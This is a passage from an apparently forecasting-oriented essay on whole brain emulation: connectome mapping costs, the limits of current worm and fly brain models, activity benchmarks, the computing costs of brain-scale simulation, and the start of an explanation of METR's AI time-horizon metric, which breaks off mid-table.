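Neurons also differ in size. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so there is about 20 times as much tissue to image and trace per neuron. The human sample has about 16,000 cells, while the same volume of the mouse sample has 120,000 neurons. An average over the whole human brain doesn't show this difference, because 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up a tenth of the volume. A team could report a low cost per neuron by scanning the cerebellum first.

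Standards of completeness vary just as much. The price of a proofread mouse neuron often covers only its nearby branches, though an axon can run across the brain. A reconstruction service might charge $500 to $1,000 per neuron even for this partial work. If the series ended at $500 in 2025 instead of $100, the halving time would be 7.7 years and the projected date of a $100 billion human map would move from 2059 to about 2093.

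Larger brains need more cuts, and each cut can damage tissue or lose a section, which leaves gaps that the software has to bridge.

### Two estimates for a mouse

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* summarises a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion, for a total of $103 to $304 per neuron. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce 500 petabytes of images, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

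The Asimov Press essay argues that recent advances in expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER could produce the same map in about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. Wellcome's estimate is 72 to 213 times as high.

PATHFINDER could account for most of the difference. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million. The essay puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million to proofread at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work. That would leave $26 million of the $100 million budget for everything else, so imaging would need to cost roughly a tenth of what Wellcome expected. At $30 an hour, proofreading alone would cost more than twice the whole budget.

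The $100 million figure therefore depends on an 84-fold gain holding across an entire brain, labour staying cheap, and expansion microscopy making imaging about ten times cheaper. These advances must also work together, but PATHFINDER's result came from electron microscope images, while LICONN used tissue expanded 16-fold and PRISM used tissue expanded fivefold. If PATHFINDER works less well on expanded tissue, barcodes might compensate, but only if they reach nearly every neuron. The $100 million is better read as a target than as a price, because the largest of the expansion experiments covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre.

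Earlier claims of this kind have been too optimistic. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk on uploading a human brain within five years, in which Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome said that scanning every synapse was feasible within a year for less than $100 million. Two years later, the largest human sample imaged at that resolution was still about one cubic millimetre.

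### What to watch

The most useful number would be an audited cost per proofread mammalian neuron, covering the whole neuron and not just its nearby branches. The audit should include failed samples, equipment and staff, and report hours of human work separately, because moving proofreading to a country with lower wages cuts the cost without any technical progress. Rubin hopes that a mouse brain will need a team of only 50, as the fly's did. At PATHFINDER's reported speed, finishing a mouse brain in five years would take about 740 full-time proofreaders, so a team of 50 would need roughly a further 15-fold gain in proofreading speed.

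Cost figures should be reported with error rates, since a team can always save money by leaving more mistakes in the map. Zanichelli and colleagues propose that projects report errors and hours of human labour per cubic micrometre, which would also allow fairer comparisons between species. Molecular labelling should be tracked separately, because a project that identifies receptors and other proteins across a large volume provides more of what an emulation needs than one that maps only the wiring of the same volume.

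For imaging, forecasters should count the cubic millimetres of mammalian tissue that all projects scan in a year at 20 nanometres or better. The next step in mice is to scan 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 percent of the brain. BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023, funds two efforts at this scale. Changes in the agency's priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected one of them, a $33 million project led from Harvard, though its technical work appears to be continuing without the agency's support. The other, led by the Allen Institute, plans to use two 91-beam microscopes over five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes.

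Funding to map a whole mouse brain would be the clearest early sign, because the money has to come years before the map. The largest recent award is for a five-year, $19 million National Science Foundation project between the University of Vermont and the University of California San Diego, announced in September 2026, according to NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026). It will build a shared imaging observatory for samples ranging from mouse neurons to shark eyes and single-celled organisms. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) notes that Davi Bock, who leads the project, ran the lab that took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. The observatory should bring more people and better methods into the field, but it isn't meant to map a whole mouse brain, and $3.8 million a year would be too little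 to do so.

A human brain scan with present machines would be hard to miss. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so imaging it with 10-nanometre voxels would take 19,000 of the fastest electron microscopes ten years. Using 20-nanometre voxels would cut that to about 2,400 machines, still far more than exist. Orders for that many microscopes would show up years before the scan was finished. A much faster imaging method would shorten the warning, but its developers would probably try it on a mouse first.

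## From a brain map to a model that behaves like the brain

Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and an ordinary computer can now run a model of its roughly 300 neurons. But nobody has built a model that reproduces everything the worm does. Scanning and hardware are ready for this animal, so neuroscience is the limiting component. Sandberg expected the least warning in this case.

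### What a connectome leaves out

One of the simplest neuron models, called leaky integrate-and-fire, makes it easy to see what is missing. The neuron's voltage V follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + Σ w_j s_j(t)

where s_j(t) is the signal arriving from neuron j, w_j is the strength of that connection, and τ sets how quickly the voltage drains back to its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, the brief pulse that most neurons use to signal, and the voltage resets. A connectome shows which connections exist, and the number of synapses between two neurons is a rough guide to the size of w_j. It doesn't contain τ or the threshold. Software can often infer from the images which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, and so whether its connections excite or inhibit.

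Suppose a neuron receives two inputs, each through ten synapses, and fires when its voltage rises by 15 millivolts. If each synapse adds 1 millivolt, the neuron fires only when both inputs are active. If each adds 2 millivolts, either input is enough. The same wiring can therefore produce different behavior depending on the strength of the synapses.

Some signals don't travel through synapses. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread between cells and change how they respond. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light, recorded the responses of others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signalling outside synapses often made the signals take different routes from those the wiring predicted.

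A scan also captures the brain at a single moment, so it doesn't show how experience would change the connections. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows which of these differences affect behaviour.

### Recording living brains

Researchers get the missing values from living animals. In calcium imaging, they give neurons a protein that glows when calcium rises inside the cell, which happens when the neuron is active. This works for many neurons at once but is too slow to show every spike. Voltage imaging is faster but gives a weaker signal. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but usually record only hundreds or a few thousand neurons.

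To fit a model, researchers run it, compare its activity with the recordings, and adjust the unknown values to reduce the difference. They then test the model on recordings they did not use for fitting. Many different sets of values can match the same recording. For example, if neurons A and B always fire together, A may drive B, or a third neuron may drive both. Researchers can distinguish these cases with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. They activate A alone and see whether B responds.

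The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish brain, about half of the worm's neurons, and about a million neurons in mouse cortex. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to see single spikes.

Zanichelli and colleagues compare recordings by their information rate, which is the number of neurons recorded simultaneously multiplied by the sampling rate (capped at 200 Hz, or 200 samples a second). The cap stops very fast electrodes from dominating the comparison. An animal's theoretical maximum information rate is its total number of neurons multiplied by 200.

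| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second | Information rate | Share of the animal's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | About 150 | 1.7 | 255 | 0.43% |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium | About 70,000 | 1 | 70,000 | 0.35% |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 25,000–33,000 | 200 | 5–6.6 million | 25–33% |
| Mouse cortex, calcium | About 1 million | 1–30 | 1–30 million | 0.007–0.2% |

The mouse row uses the usual range of speeds for calcium imaging. The voltage recording looks far ahead of the others, but it comes from one fish and a method still in development.

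The information rates of neural recordings have grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every 2.6 years. At that pace, recordings would reach the maximum rate for a whole mouse brain between about 2048 and 2060. It will probably take longer, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes displace the cells around them. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains at single-neuron resolution to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

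The measure also treats speed and coverage as interchangeable. A million neurons sampled once a second score the same as 5,000 neurons sampled 200 times a second, although the first recording misses fast changes in activity and the second covers far fewer neurons. It doesn't include duration either, and even the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of an animal's life. Most of the large recordings also require researchers to hold the animal's head still.

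If nobody can record a whole mammalian brain, modellers will have to infer what its neurons do from their structure. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning the rules for doing this in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can collect both maps and recordings, and then applying them to mammals. Small successes suggest this could work. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model of about 3,000 neurons from one zebrafish's brainstem, which helps hold the eyes steady. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. But they also used earlier experiments to help set up the model, so the prediction did not come from the map alone.

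### How existing models compare with a minimal emulation

To count as a minimal brain emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, a model must:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- include diverse cell types;
- represent each neuron at least as a point, as the equation above does;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

The web summary of their report sets the coverage threshold at 95 percent of neurons, while the full report uses 90 percent. These criteria are minimum requirements, and a model could meet all of them and still predict behaviour badly. None of them requires learning, so a frozen emulation could meet them too.

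Volunteers and researchers began OpenWorm in 2011 to simulate the worm from its ion channels to its muscles. Its developers had measurements for only some of the channels and used values from other species for the rest. The simulated worm can crawl, but the neural model drives the body without receiving signals back from it.

BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds that feedback, and its simulated worm zigzags towards food as a real one does. Its neurons are more detailed than the minimum requires, but it includes only 136, or 45 percent of the worm's neurons. Its developers also fitted the synaptic strengths to recorded activity, so a match with such activity is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

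Fly models come closer to the coverage threshold. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) turns the connectome of the fly's central brain into a network of more than 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with connections based on the wiring and the predicted neurotransmitters. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The model also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and experiments that activated neurons in real flies confirmed this.

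This is the strongest evidence so far that wiring can predict function across a brain, although the tests covered only feeding and grooming. The model meets most of the minimal criteria but is weak on cell diversity, because it leaves out the differences in ion channels and shape that make real neurons respond differently. It also excludes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons that move the legs and about a fifth of all neurons in the central nervous system.

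### What controlled the virtual fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body. The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, described several behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" and gave the earlier brain model's accuracy in predicting motor behaviour as 95 percent. That figure means little without a baseline, because if only 5 in 100 neurons trigger a movement, a model that always predicts no movement is also 95 percent accurate.

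Eon Systems soon published a more modest account. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and passes the results to controllers that move the joints.

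| Behaviour | Contribution of the connectome model | What the engineers added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in one type of descending neuron sets forward speed | Controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs |
| Turning | Two types of descending neuron set the direction | A hand-chosen rule converts their activity into a turn |
| Grooming | Signals from the antennae activate the neurons that trigger grooming | Virtual dust starts it, and controllers carry out the movements |
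| Feeding | Taste signals activate a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube | The body model turns that activity into movement |
| Vision | Signals from a separate visual model enter the brain model | They currently have little effect on behaviour |

The connectome therefore helped select actions, while trained controllers produced the leg movements. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in groups. The model also leaves out hunger and almost all learning, so it responds to sugar the same way whether or not the fly has just eaten. Eon Systems itself warns that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can reproduce the fly's full range of behaviour.

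Bingni Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe et al., 2026). They connected a worm's 302-neuron network to a virtual fly's body, linking 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They left the worm network untrained and used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, to train a separate network that converted the worm's motor activity into forces on the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. The team argues that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, because all the learning took place in the added network. The journal *eLife* judged the evidence for the main point solid but asked for more extensive analysis.

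In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus makes the same criticism of Eon's fly. He says any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon has not published enough detail to show that its model is more accurate. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, accepts that the model "is not a full blown copy of a fly" and prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He co-wrote the 2025 report that set the minimal criteria, and that report discloses that he holds shares in Eon.

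The criticism is convincing for walking but less so for grooming and feeding. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas the company says it used controllers trained to imitate flies and chose the links to the brain model by hand. If the company's description is right, training was less able to compensate for a wrong brain model, and random wiring would be unlikely to carry signals from the antennae specifically to the grooming neurons. Eon could check this by shuffling the brain model's connections and leaving everything else unchanged. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) compared an earlier fly model of 20,089 neurons with a shuffled version. Until Eon publishes such a comparison, the virtual fly adds little to the evidence from Shiu's original experiments.

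The next step would be for the wiring to generate the leg movements. The male fly connectome includes the nerve cord, so the map needed for this now exists. A 2025 preprint by Pugliese and colleagues, including Brunton, used connectome simulations to identify a circuit that could produce the rhythm of walking. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a controller with the structure of the fly's connectome and trained it by deep reinforcement learning. It walks stably, but the training also shaped the walking, which can obscure how much the wiring contributes.

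### Predicting activity

Activity-prediction benchmarks give every team the same recordings and score how well their models forecast what the neurons do next. Lueckmann and colleagues released ZAPBench, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, in 2025. It contains about two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, recorded about once a second under nine conditions, such as flashing lights and moving patterns. Models train on part of the data from eight conditions and are then tested separately on the rest of that data and on the ninth condition, which is not used in training. The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and recorded brightness.

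Immer and colleagues predicted the raw video of the brain instead of each neuron's activity trace. Their model was more accurate than the trace-based models when given only a short stretch of past activity, and about as accurate when given a longer one. In the ninth condition, it did better predicting one step ahead than over longer periods. Training it first on two other fish did not improve its predictions for the third.

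Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. In the design that improved most with more data, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. They estimate that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms. If the trend held, that much data would cut the error about ninefold.

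A model could score perfectly on such a benchmark without being an emulation. These models learn patterns in the recordings without being constrained by the brain's wiring, so their predictions may fail when someone removes a neuron or puts the animal in a new situation. ZAPBench will become more informative once its fish has a connectome, because teams could then measure how much the wiring improves the predictions. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome to take about another year.

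### Digital twins of human brains

In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

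According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the project will use two scanners that work from outside the head. One is a powerful MRI machine that tracks changes in blood oxygen at a resolution of about a millimetre, and the other detects the brain's magnetic fields to the millisecond. In the first of ten experimental campaigns, participants will watch, remember and describe scenes. The team will test its model on conditions left out of training and on other groups' data, and will compare it with simpler models.

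The result will be a simulation, not an emulation. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, so one point in the MRI image averages their effects, and many different arrangements of those neurons would produce the same average. The project's main scientific bet is that a model that has to match both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will reveal finer detail than either scan records. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute suggests that the model's detail could rival recordings from inside the brain. Researchers could test this in patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

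Existing digital brain twins are much coarser. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people. Each model divides the brain into 90 regions, or almost a billion neurons per region. Models fitted to individuals matched the scans an average of 12 percent better than group models did. They could help doctors study disease, but they don't recover anyone's memories or skills.

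More computing power would not solve this. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes the mathematician Thomas Nowotny, who distinguishes simulations as large as a brain from simulations of the brain. A review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, proposes rating digital twins by how much biological measurement constrains them instead of by how many neurons they contain. On that scale, the Stanford project would count as progress in measuring whole human brains, but it would give little indication of when a working copy might arrive.

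### Tests that would show real progress

The most useful result would be a model that predicts an animal's brain activity from its structure alone. Researchers would set the model's values using rules learned from other animals, and look at this animal's recordings only to score the result. They should also score a shuffled version of the same wiring and measure how well one recording of the animal predicts a repeat. A forecaster could then calculate

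score = (r_model − r_shuffled) / (r_repeat − r_shuffled)

where each r is a correlation with the recorded activity. If the model reaches 0.5, the shuffled version 0.3 and the repeat recording 0.8, the score is 0.4. A score of zero would mean that the details of the wiring added nothing, and a score of one that the model predicted the animal as well as a second recording does.

Predicting the effects of perturbations a model hasn't seen is a harder test, because continuing familiar patterns isn't enough to pass. Modellers could already run this test on the worm data from Randi and colleagues by fitting a model to some of the 23,433 neuron pairs and predicting the rest. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed going further by measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments.

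Learning over days matters most for copyable human-like capital, and researchers can test for it in simple animals. Worms learn which smells go with food, and male flies remember being rejected by a female the next time they court. Researchers could give a living animal and its model the same experiences, then compare their behaviour several days later. Genetically identical flies also differ in lasting habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right. If models of individual flies reproduced each fly's habits, that would be the first good evidence that a scan can capture what makes one animal different from another.

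Any success should also hold in a second animal that the modellers did not use to develop their method. Success in another fly would show that the method doesn't depend on one unusually good dataset. Success in a mouse would matter more to a forecaster, because it would suggest that the rules learned in small animals carry over to mammals. The wait for a human emulation would then depend mainly on scanning and computing.

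## The computing a brain-scale model needs and what it would cost to run

Even with a complete scan and an accurate model of every neuron, an emulation needs a computer that can hold and run it. The memory and processing power required depend mainly on how much biological detail the model includes, and nobody yet knows how much detail is enough.

### How detail changes the requirement

The leaky integrate-and-fire equation in the previous section treats a neuron as a single point with one voltage. A compartment model divides the neuron into segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, so it can represent signals that build up in one branch. More detailed models also track the chemicals inside each segment, and the most detailed follow individual molecules. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what simulating a human brain would require at several of these levels of detail. The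 last column counts floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (petabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, point neurons | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 8 | 10^18 |
| 5, compartments | 10^15 compartments, ten variables each | 10 | 10^22 |
| 6, metabolites | 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments | 1,000 | 10^25 |
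| 8, protein states | 1,000 proteins in ten states per compartment | 100,000 | 10^27 |
| 10, single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 3.1 × 10^11 | 10^43 |

Moving from point neurons to compartments adds little memory but multiplies the arithmetic by 10,000. The compartment row is based on about 10,000 compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues use point neurons in their simpler reference model and five compartments per neuron in the more detailed one. According to the 2026 memo discussed earlier, running the five-compartment model for a human brain would take 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, about 700 times less than the roadmap's figure. A faithful model might still need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

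The roadmap also forecast that $1 million would buy 10^18 operations a second in 2019 if supercomputer trends continued, or in 2042 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. The supercomputer El Capitan reached 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second in 2024. If it cost $600 million, which Zanichelli and colleagues give as typical for such machines, 10^18 operations a second still cost about $345 million. At the slower trend's rate of a tenfold improvement every 6.4 years, that price would fall to $1 million around 2040. The 2042 forecast has held up well, though AI processors do arithmetic more cheaply for programs that can use less precise numbers.

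### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a bigger problem than storage. Zanichelli and colleagues now find that the main hardware limits for models of mammalian brains are memory capacity and the interconnect, the links that carry data between processors. Every two years, peak processing speed has grown about threefold, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can read and write its memory) 1.6-fold, and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates give gains of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

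Memory speed badly limits brain models because they do little arithmetic on each piece of data they fetch. A program that updated all 170 trillion synapses in a human brain every 0.1 milliseconds, with 16 bytes per synapse, would have to read 27 exabytes a second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, reads about 3 terabytes a second and holds 80 gigabytes.

| Task | H100s needed if every synapse updates at every step | H100s needed if synapses update only when a spike arrives |
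|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 4,700 |
| Reading memory | 9 million | 12,000–145,000 |
| Holding the model | 34,000 | 34,000 |

The last column describes event-driven simulation. A synapse's variables decay predictably between spikes, so the program can wait until the next spike arrives and then calculate the synapse's current state. Each update takes about 100 operations instead of eight, but it might happen once a second instead of 10,000 times. This reduces the total arithmetic about 44-fold. It can't fall much further in this model, because the neurons' compartments still need updating at every step.

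The memo concludes that storing the model then becomes the main limit, but this depends on how often neurons fire. The memo assumes that each neuron averages one spike a second and that scattered memory reads run at 10 to 30 percent of a processor's top speed. Energy models of rodent cortex use four spikes a second. At that rate, reading memory would take 48,000 to 145,000 H100s, more than storing the model does.

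Neuromorphic computers are designed to work in this event-driven way. One of the largest, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 such machines to have as many neurons as a human brain, and about 1,300 to have as many synapses.

### The largest runs so far

A model with as many neurons as a human brain has already been run, though much more slowly than a brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). With neurons firing seven times a second on average, it took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. The 2026 memo gives a time of about 120 seconds for what seems to be the same system.

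The model is much simpler than a brain. It has about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 2,000 in the estimates above. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), it advances in steps of one millisecond, ten times as long as the steps assumed above. Its wiring can't be that of a particular person, because there is no human connectome to copy.

The run also shows how far a machine's real performance can fall below its rating. In 65 seconds, the GPUs could in theory perform 8.2 × 10^18 operations. Ten operations per synapse at every step would have used only 6 percent of that. Most of the time was probably spent moving data and waiting for the slowest processor.

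Other teams are working at a similar scale. Tangermann reports that researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre have shown that a spiking network could be scaled up on the JUPITER supercomputer to the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) names memory and processing speed as the two main challenges at brain scale, and states that no GPU software for point neurons had yet scaled to a whole computing cluster while meeting neuroscientists' accuracy standards.

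The most detailed large brain simulation models the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and Japanese partners announced it in November 2025. Dueweke (2025), writing for the institute, describes almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron has many compartments, and the team built the model from the institute's data on cell types and connections. The human brain has about 6,500 times as many synapses, so a human model at the same level of detail would need roughly 6,500 times as much memory.

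Dueweke's announcement shows the simulated cortex in its resting state. It doesn't give the simulation's speed relative to real time or compare its activity with recordings from living mice. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, calls it "a technical milestone". That seems right, since a simulation like this shows that a computer can run the model but not that the model behaves like a mouse's cortex.

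### What an hour would cost

The computing needed to run a brain-scale model can be estimated from a single neuron. A human brain has about 2,000 synapses per neuron. If each synapse receives one spike a second and each spike takes 100 operations, a neuron's synapses need about 200,000 operations a second. The neuron itself needs at most 40,000 more if it is modeled as a point, or 3.45 million more if it is modeled with five compartments. For memory, the roadmap allows 8 bytes per connection for point neurons, and the memo uses 16 bytes for the more detailed model.

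| | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, per neuron | 0.24 million | 3.65 million |
| Memory per neuron | 16 KB | 32 KB |
| Operations per second, 86 billion neurons | 2.0 × 10^16 | 3.1 × 10^17 |
| Memory, 86 billion neurons | 1.4 petabytes | 2.7 petabytes |
| Processors with 288 GB, for memory alone | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| H100s with 80 GB, for memory alone | 17,000 | 34,000 |
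| Rent per hour, at $2 per H100 | $34,000 | $68,000 |

The $2 hourly rate is the memo's figure for renting an H100 in the cloud. The emulation would cost 680 to 1,360 times as much as a person paid the $50 hourly wage used in the first section. Processors with 288 GB of memory would reduce the number of machines, but would save money only if each rented for less than $7.20 an hour.

Both models are frozen, so neither could learn a job. The memo estimates that learning would roughly double the memory each synapse needs, but that storing numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses would offset some of the increase. Its estimate for a model that learns is about 20,000 H100s, which would cost about $40,000 an hour, with a range of $20,000 to $80,000. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such pruning.

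Human neurons may also need more computing than these averages suggest. The rent would rise to between $200,000 and $400,000 an hour with the 10^15 connections assumed in the roadmap, nearly six times as many as in the table. Modeling each neuron with more compartments would raise it further. Simulating a body and its surroundings would add little, because a convincing virtual environment needs only several hundred trillion operations a second.

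These costs are far too high for ordinary work but not for a first demonstration. xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, called Colossus, with 8 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold either model. If five compartments per neuron are enough and the interconnect is fast enough, the limiting component will probably be scanning or neuroscience rather than hardware.

### Could emulations compete with purpose-built AI?

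The 2026 memo argues that they could not, at least for cognitive work. It estimates that an emulation would run at most about five times human speed, because all the processors must finish each 0.1-millisecond step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds for each step, and the neurons' arithmetic alone would take about 11. At one to five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the $200 that the memo assumes for a senior professional. The same processors could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

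According to the memo, cheaper computers also probably wouldn't close the gap with AI. Evolution shaped the brain under tight physical limits, and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. An emulation has to reproduce all of that, while AI developers can leave it out. The memo also predicts that general AI will arrive first and keep improving while researchers finish the emulation. Emulations would then be worth their price only for work that requires a particular person.

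An emulation might be cheaper to run if it were compressed. The memo cites an estimate that 10^15 operations a second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. About 15 H100s could supply that for $30 an hour, less than the $50 wage, if memory needs shrank as well. Developers might compress the emulation by distillation, which means training a smaller network on its activity. According to the memo, this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but is much less certain to work for months of learning and changing beliefs, which matter more in a job.

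Commenters on Hanson's blog have discussed a cruder saving, removing the parts of the mind that a job doesn't use. Others replied that workers need social skills to deal with colleagues and customers, and that people may also use spatial abilities for abstract reasoning. If so, there may be less to remove than it seems.

Hanson's case for emulations depends more on whether emulations or AI comes first. If copying a brain doesn't require understanding it, emulations might arrive while AI designers are still looking for the right principles. A commenter on his blog objected that anyone who knows which details of the brain can be left out already understands something useful for designing AI. Rapid progress in AI has since weakened Hanson's case further.

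Hanson has also proposed a bet on how much emulations will matter economically. He suggested a deadline of fewer than ten doublings of the economy after renting an emulation costs about as much as the median wage. One commenter offered to bet that emulations' salaries would always total less than 10 percent of GDP. Hanson's wage threshold is useful for forecasters, but reaching it would only make emulations competitive with people. Emulations would still have to compete with AI systems that might be cheaper.

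### Tracking the cost of a brain-second

The best single measure of progress is the cost of simulating one second of brain activity:

cost per brain-second = N × p × s / 3,600

where N is the number of processors, p the hourly rent of each, and s the number of seconds the machine takes to simulate one second. For the 2022 run, N is 14,012 and s is 65. At $2 an hour, a rate for much newer processors, each brain-second would cost about $506. The memo's estimate of 20,000 H100s running in real time comes to $11, and a person paid $50 an hour costs 1.4 cents a second.

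Forecasters should compare costs only between models with the same number of synapses and compartments, the same time step and the same ability to learn. Otherwise a team could halve the cost by leaving out half the synapses. Forecasters should record s separately from cost, because a model that takes 65 seconds to simulate one second can't hold a conversation or control a robot, however cheap it is.

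Memory bandwidth per dollar and memory capacity per dollar are more informative hardware trends than arithmetic per dollar. Cutting the running cost from $40,000 to $50 an hour takes an 800-fold improvement. With processor prices constant, that would take about 12 years if running costs fell as fast as arithmetic speed has grown, but about 28 years if they fell only as fast as memory bandwidth has grown. Better software could shorten either wait, and it would show up in the cost per brain-second before any hardware series.

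## AI capability: how much human work a system can complete

AI companies already sell systems that do some skilled work, so forecasters can test these systems on that work, which they can't yet do with brain emulations. The best-known test comes from METR, a nonprofit research organisation. METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate.

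The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes a person, not how long the system works. AI agents, systems that carry out many steps using software tools, usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time-horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

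1. Pay skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Two people who took two hours and eight hours would give four hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
2. Run the AI agent on each task about six times, and score every run as a pass or a fail.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the human time.
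4. Read off the task lengths at which the curve passes 50 percent and 80 percent.

The curve is a logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Turning the formula around gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

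At 80 percent, the term in brackets is 1/4, so a system with a 50 percent horizon of four hours and a β of 1 has an 80 percent horizon of one hour.

### How the series has moved

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
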